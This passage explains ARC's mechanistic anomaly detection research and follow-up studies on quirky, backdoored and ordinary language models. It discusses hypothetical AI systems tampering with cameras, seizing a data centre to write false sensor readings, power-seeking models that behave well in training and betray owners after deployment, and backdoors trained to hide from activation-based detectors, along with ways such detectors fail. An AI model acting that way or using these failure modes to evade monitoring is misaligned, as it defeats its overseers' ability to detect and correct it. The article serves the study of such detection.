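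The number 561 doesn't refute the conjecture, because better primality tests exist. Christiano worries that training might find a computation like the Fermat test without finding the discriminator. Mathematicians were in that position themselves until the 1970s. The better tests are somewhat more complex than Fermat's, so they could be much harder to learn.

One solution would be a general recipe for turning the original computation into a discriminator. As a simplified example, Christiano imagines specifying a stronger test by pointing at parts of the Fermat test and adding the instruction "randomize these parts". If pointing at the parts took fewer parameters than describing the Fermat test, learning the stronger test might be no harder than learning the Fermat test was.

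Christiano thought such a recipe most plausible for a randomised version of another primality test, called AKS. This test replaces the number a with a + X, where X is an algebraic symbol. If n is prime, (a + X)ⁿ equals a + Xⁿ once every coefficient is reduced to its remainder after division by n. For example, (1 + X)³ = 1 + 3X + 3X² + X³, and the two middle terms vanish because their coefficients are divisible by 3. In (1 + X)⁵⁶¹, the coefficient of X³ leaves a remainder of 187 when divided by 561, so 561 isn't prime. A large n gives too many coefficients to write out, so the test keeps the expression short by treating X^r as 1 for some small number r. Composite numbers still fail with high probability.

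The change from a to a + X is small, but nobody knew an automatic recipe for choosing it. Such a recipe couldn't use facts about numbers, since it is also supposed to work for vaults and cameras. But applying it to the Fermat test would have revealed something fundamental about primes that mathematicians didn't know until the 1970s. Christiano calls this "a tall order". Even a short recipe might not solve the problem, because the Fermat test might still be easier for gradient descent to learn than the choice of which parts to randomise.

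### If the conjecture is false

If some distinct mechanisms can't be told apart efficiently, mechanistic anomaly detection can't work in general, and many other approaches have the same problem. A penalty that favours honest reporters is useless if training can't find a reporter that recognises tampering. Interpretability doesn't help, because even someone who understood the whole network would have no efficient way to sort its predictions by mechanism. Debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, fails if the best plans come from an opaque predictor, although this might lead to a less capable system rather than a tampered camera.

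In that case, the predictor would in some sense not know whether the diamond was safe. Christiano finds this extremely weird but doesn't think it makes the system harmless, because the system could still choose competent and disastrous actions.

As fallbacks, developers could install so many different sensors that fooling them all is harder than doing the task, and have other AI systems check the recordings for anything odd. But if a "sensor reading" is defined as whatever is stored in a certain data centre, a system that takes over the data centre can write any reading. Christiano also dislikes a world where the most capable systems would tamper if they could and are stopped only by the defenders' greater power.

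A more modest aim is to build sensors that nobody could fool by accident. Developers would then only need to recognise deliberate tampering, which the part of the system that proposes actions might be able to detect even if the predictor can't. This is unproven, though the prime number example doesn't easily apply to a system that proposes actions.

Christiano's remaining suggestion is to define what it means for a system to know what is going on, design methods that work for systems that meet this definition, and check that real systems meet it. Primality may be a special case because it is more like a raw fact than something with interesting internal structure. A system that understands in detail how cameras and diamonds work mechanically might not have the same blind spot.

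### What ARC and a former researcher have said since

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since worked more on finding explanations than on using them to detect anomalies. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one ARC researcher's personal account, lists anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan and describes it as "mostly on the back burner". According to the account, nobody has yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture or found serious evidence for it. The researcher can't explain how it would work, although many colleagues remain optimistic.

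ARC currently plans to record each structure as it appears in the weights during training, because obfuscation could hide the mechanisms of a finished model. This record might make it possible to find a discriminator that can't be found from the finished network alone.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano considers it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. The earlier 20% was the probability that a conjecture is true, so the 10% doesn't revise it.

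A former ARC researcher doubts that anyone can usefully distinguish normal reasons from abnormal ones. Suppose a robber attacks the vault with a swarm of tiny robots, which never happened in the trusted scenes. The AI system shoots them down, and the diamond drops back into place. A detector strict enough to flag tampering might flag this too, even though the system did its job. A looser detector might miss a model that always does whatever will gain it the most power. Such a model behaves well in training and acts against its owners later, in both cases for the same reason.

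ARC has considered another sign of tampering, which is that it looks incoherent when half done. Testing for this means ablating actions instead of activations. Suppose a system doctors two cameras. If we delete one of those two actions and predict the footage again, one camera shows a diamond and the other shows an empty pedestal. If the system instead protects the diamond by locking two doors, deleting one of those actions might let a thief in, but the cameras would still agree.

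The former researcher points out that the test can fail in both directions. If the system hires someone to doctor both cameras, deleting the hiring leaves the cameras in agreement, so the test misses the tampering. If the system is defending both cameras from a robber who is trying to doctor them, deleting half of the defence makes the cameras disagree, so the test flags an honest system. Checking every subset of actions would also take exponential time, though a good search might avoid that.

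### What counts as a mechanistic anomaly?

ARC defines the task more precisely. Let f(x) be some measure of a model's output on input x, and let E[f] be its average over a trusted dataset. The task is to determine how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] on a new input x* comes from the reasons that make f vary on trusted inputs. Suppose the average is 0.2 and the new value is 1.0. If those reasons alone would give 0.9, they account for 0.7 of the 0.8 difference. If they would give 0.25, they account for only 0.05, and something else is probably responsible for most of the difference.

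Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. A mechanistic anomaly can occur on an input that looks normal, and a model can also handle a strange input in the normal way.

ARC's Mark Xu told AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI risk, that the aim is to get some guarantee that a system uses the same kinds of reasoning in new situations as in training. Xu's example is a system that constantly checks whether it could get away with murder. The answer is always no in training but eventually yes after deployment. This example illustrates the former researcher's objection, because the system runs the same check throughout and only the result changes.

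ARC suggested practising on cases where the mechanisms are known. The simplest are backdoors, where someone trains a model to misbehave whenever its input contains a trigger. In more natural cases, two ordinary mechanisms can produce the same output. A model asked whether at least one of two claims is true might answer "yes" because it believes the first or because it believes the second. A model writing a story might have a character get a question wrong because the model doesn't know the answer or because it thinks the character wouldn't know it.

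### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues built a larger set of test cases in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained Bob. On questions about whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, for example, Bob's rule is to say yes if the city's longitude is greater than 0. A model that has learned both rules says yes for Tokyo with either name, but for different reasons, and says yes for New York only with Alice. Training eight base models on each of 12 sets of questions produced 96 quirky models.

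The detector learned what was normal from Alice's easiest questions alone. For each layer, Mallen and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to predict Alice's answer. They collected the probes' scores from all layers into a list x, fitted a bell-shaped distribution to these lists, and measured how far each new list was from the average:

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

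where μ is the average list and Σ records how much the scores vary and how they vary together. Suppose two scores both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The pair (1, 1) has a distance of about 1.0 and the pair (1, −1) has a distance of about 4.5. Each score is equally ordinary by itself, but the second combination is very unusual.

The detectors had to separate Bob's hardest questions from Alice's hardest questions. They were scored by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random anomalous example above a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average AUROC was 0.94 with logistic regression probes, and between 0.90 and 0.95 across seven kinds of probe. The detectors were nearly perfect on most of the tasks where the models had learned to behave very differently for Bob.

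The models also seemed to represent the right answers while giving Bob's. The best probes, trained only on Alice's easy questions, identified the right answers to Bob's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.79. That is 75% of the way from 0.53, the score for probes trained to copy Bob, to 0.87, the score for probes on Alice's own hard questions. In later layers, the probes were more likely to follow the model's output.

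However, EleutherAI, the research group behind much of this work, later pointed out that a detector could get a perfect score just by checking whether the prompt contained "Alice" or "Bob".

### Detectors that observe and detectors that intervene

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) made this shortcut harder to use by giving each character 16 possible names. The trusted data used four of Alice's names, and the test used twelve new names for each character. On nearly every task, detection was as hard or harder with the new names.

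They also compared many more detectors on two models. Most only observe activations, and one rephrases the prompt. The others use attribution patching to estimate how changing particular activations would affect the answer or a probe's accuracy. The table shows average AUROC for detectors that were given only trusted data.

| Detector | Observes or intervenes? | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
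| Distance of activations from the trusted average | Observes | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Comparison with the nearest trusted activations | Observes | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Number of sparse autoencoder features never active on trusted data | Observes | not reported | 0.737 |
| Probe for common misconceptions | Observes | 0.642 | not reported |
| Effect of averaging each attention head on the answer | Estimates an intervention | 0.850 | 0.730 |
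| Effect of averaging each attention head on a probe | Estimates an intervention | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Change in the answer when the prompt is rephrased | Intervenes on the prompt | 0.506 | not reported |

For the two rows about averaging heads, the score comes from comparing the estimated effects with those of the nearest trusted examples. None of these detectors replaces activations with values from another input, so the study doesn't test how well resampling would do.

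Detection varied widely between tasks. Averaged over detectors, the AUROC for squaring numbers was 0.96 in Mistral and 0.97 in Llama. For judging whether a review is positive, it was 0.49 in Mistral and 0.53 in Llama, about the same as guessing. For questions about city populations, it was 0.91 in Mistral but 0.49 in Llama. This is partly because Llama never learned to behave differently for Bob on some tasks. But it did learn to do so for reviews and populations, and detection still failed on both.

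In Mistral, the distance detector scored 0.83 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer, as they do for Tokyo, and 0.79 on questions where their answers differ. So the detector doesn't depend on the answer being wrong. It might still depend on the name, since the two groups of names could affect the activations differently even when the individual names are new.

Detectors that observe activations mostly found the same anomalies. The distance detector's results correlated at 0.97 with those of the nearest-neighbour version and 0.99 with those of the autoencoder version, but at only 0.60 with those of a detector based on estimated interventions. The intervention-based detector sometimes did modestly better than chance where the distance detector didn't, while the reverse was much less common. This suggests interventions provide some separate information, but simply combining the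 two kinds of detector didn't improve the results.

A detector can do better if it is given the unlabelled test examples in advance, because it can then search for a direction in which they vary more than trusted ones. The best such method scored 0.94 in Mistral and 0.79 in Llama. Johnston and colleagues compare this to improving a filter by collecting failures over time. This approach wouldn't help if the first failure were a disaster.

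### Changing the weights

An attacker can also design inputs that trigger harmful behaviour while keeping the activations close to normal. Keenan and colleagues therefore perturb a model's weights instead of reading its activations:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the model by adjusting its weights around their trained values.
2. Measure each copy's loss on trusted examples and on the new input. For the new input, treat the original model's answer as correct.
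3. Check whether the losses rise and fall together across the copies.

Suppose an image classifier recognises aeroplanes by their wings but also answers "aeroplane" whenever it sees a small checkerboard in the corner. Some altered copies of the classifier will be worse at recognising wings, so their losses will rise on all ordinary pictures of aeroplanes. Their loss on a picture of a cat with a checkerboard will hardly change, because that answer doesn't depend on wings. The low correlation between the loss on the cat picture and the losses on the aeroplane pictures marks the cat picture as an anomaly, even though the original classifier gives the same answer for all of them.

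On backdoored language models, the method had an AUROC of at least 0.98 for every type of backdoor, including backdoors in models trained to hide them from detectors that read activations. Keenan and colleagues also report early evidence that the method can detect other anomalies, such as images altered to fool a classifier.

They argue on theoretical grounds that a hidden mechanism must mostly use combinations of weights that hardly affect normal performance, since otherwise it would damage that performance and people would notice. This is plausible for a backdoor that someone added to a working model. The argument might not apply to a model that used the same weights to behave well in training and badly later, for the same reason that Xu's example is difficult.

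### Predicting what a changed prompt would do

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviour that, unlike backdoors and quirks, nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, explained code containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the real range is 2 to 11. When the researchers' system changed only the parameter names, to a and b, the mistake appeared in just 1 of 30 responses, so the misleading names were evidently the cause.

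An AI agent ran thousands of such investigations, mostly on real conversations between people and chatbots. Each experiment changed the prompt and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. Karvonen and colleagues then turned the results into claims that a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was at most 15 points.

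A second AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, predicted which claims were true. It always saw the original conversation. In some runs it could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the target model's activations. The table shows the AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma, with two other predictors for comparison.

| What the predictor had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
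| Plus an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Plus a natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Plus a sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript. This held for a second target model and for different numbers of tool calls. Claude Fable 5 also searched overnight for better prompts and settings, but that didn't help either.

The tools did affect the predictions. The natural language autoencoder mostly pushed Opus towards answering that an edit would make no difference. Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% when the edit made no difference, but fell from 73% to 63% when it did. In one case, Gemma had used the channel name "xqc" in a request about the streaming site Twitch, copying it from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so Opus concluded that Gemma had picked a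 celebrity and that changing the default wouldn't matter. Without the autoencoder, Opus had leaned towards the right answer.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. For claims where the edit mattered, the descriptions that Opus requested stated the causal link in only 3 of 479 cases. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that activations may not contain enough information about causes, in which case a tool would need to examine the weights or circuits. It might also be that activations do contain this information, but current tools don't extract it.

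The study deliberately excluded activation patching and other interventions. It determined the right answers by changing the prompt and rerunning the model, so a predictor that could change activations would come close to running the same experiment. The negative result therefore applies to tools that only read activations, and doesn't show whether interventions would help.

The team's work, which it summarises in *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, concerns fairly simple behaviours whose causes people can remove by editing the prompt. In that summary, a coauthor argues that interpretability is most likely to help where such edits are impractical. For example, a model might behave well only because it suspects a test, and it is hard to write a realistic scenario in which a model could kill someone. The team still regards causal claims based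 on interpretability tools as only suggestive until someone checks them by intervening.

The same kinds of tools had worked on models with planted quirks. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because narrow training leaves traces that don't belong in the conversation. If a model has learned to keep a secret word, for instance, a tool can look for an active concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. But when Gemma misread randomNum, the cause was already in the prompt, and the difficulty was telling which part of the prompt it was.
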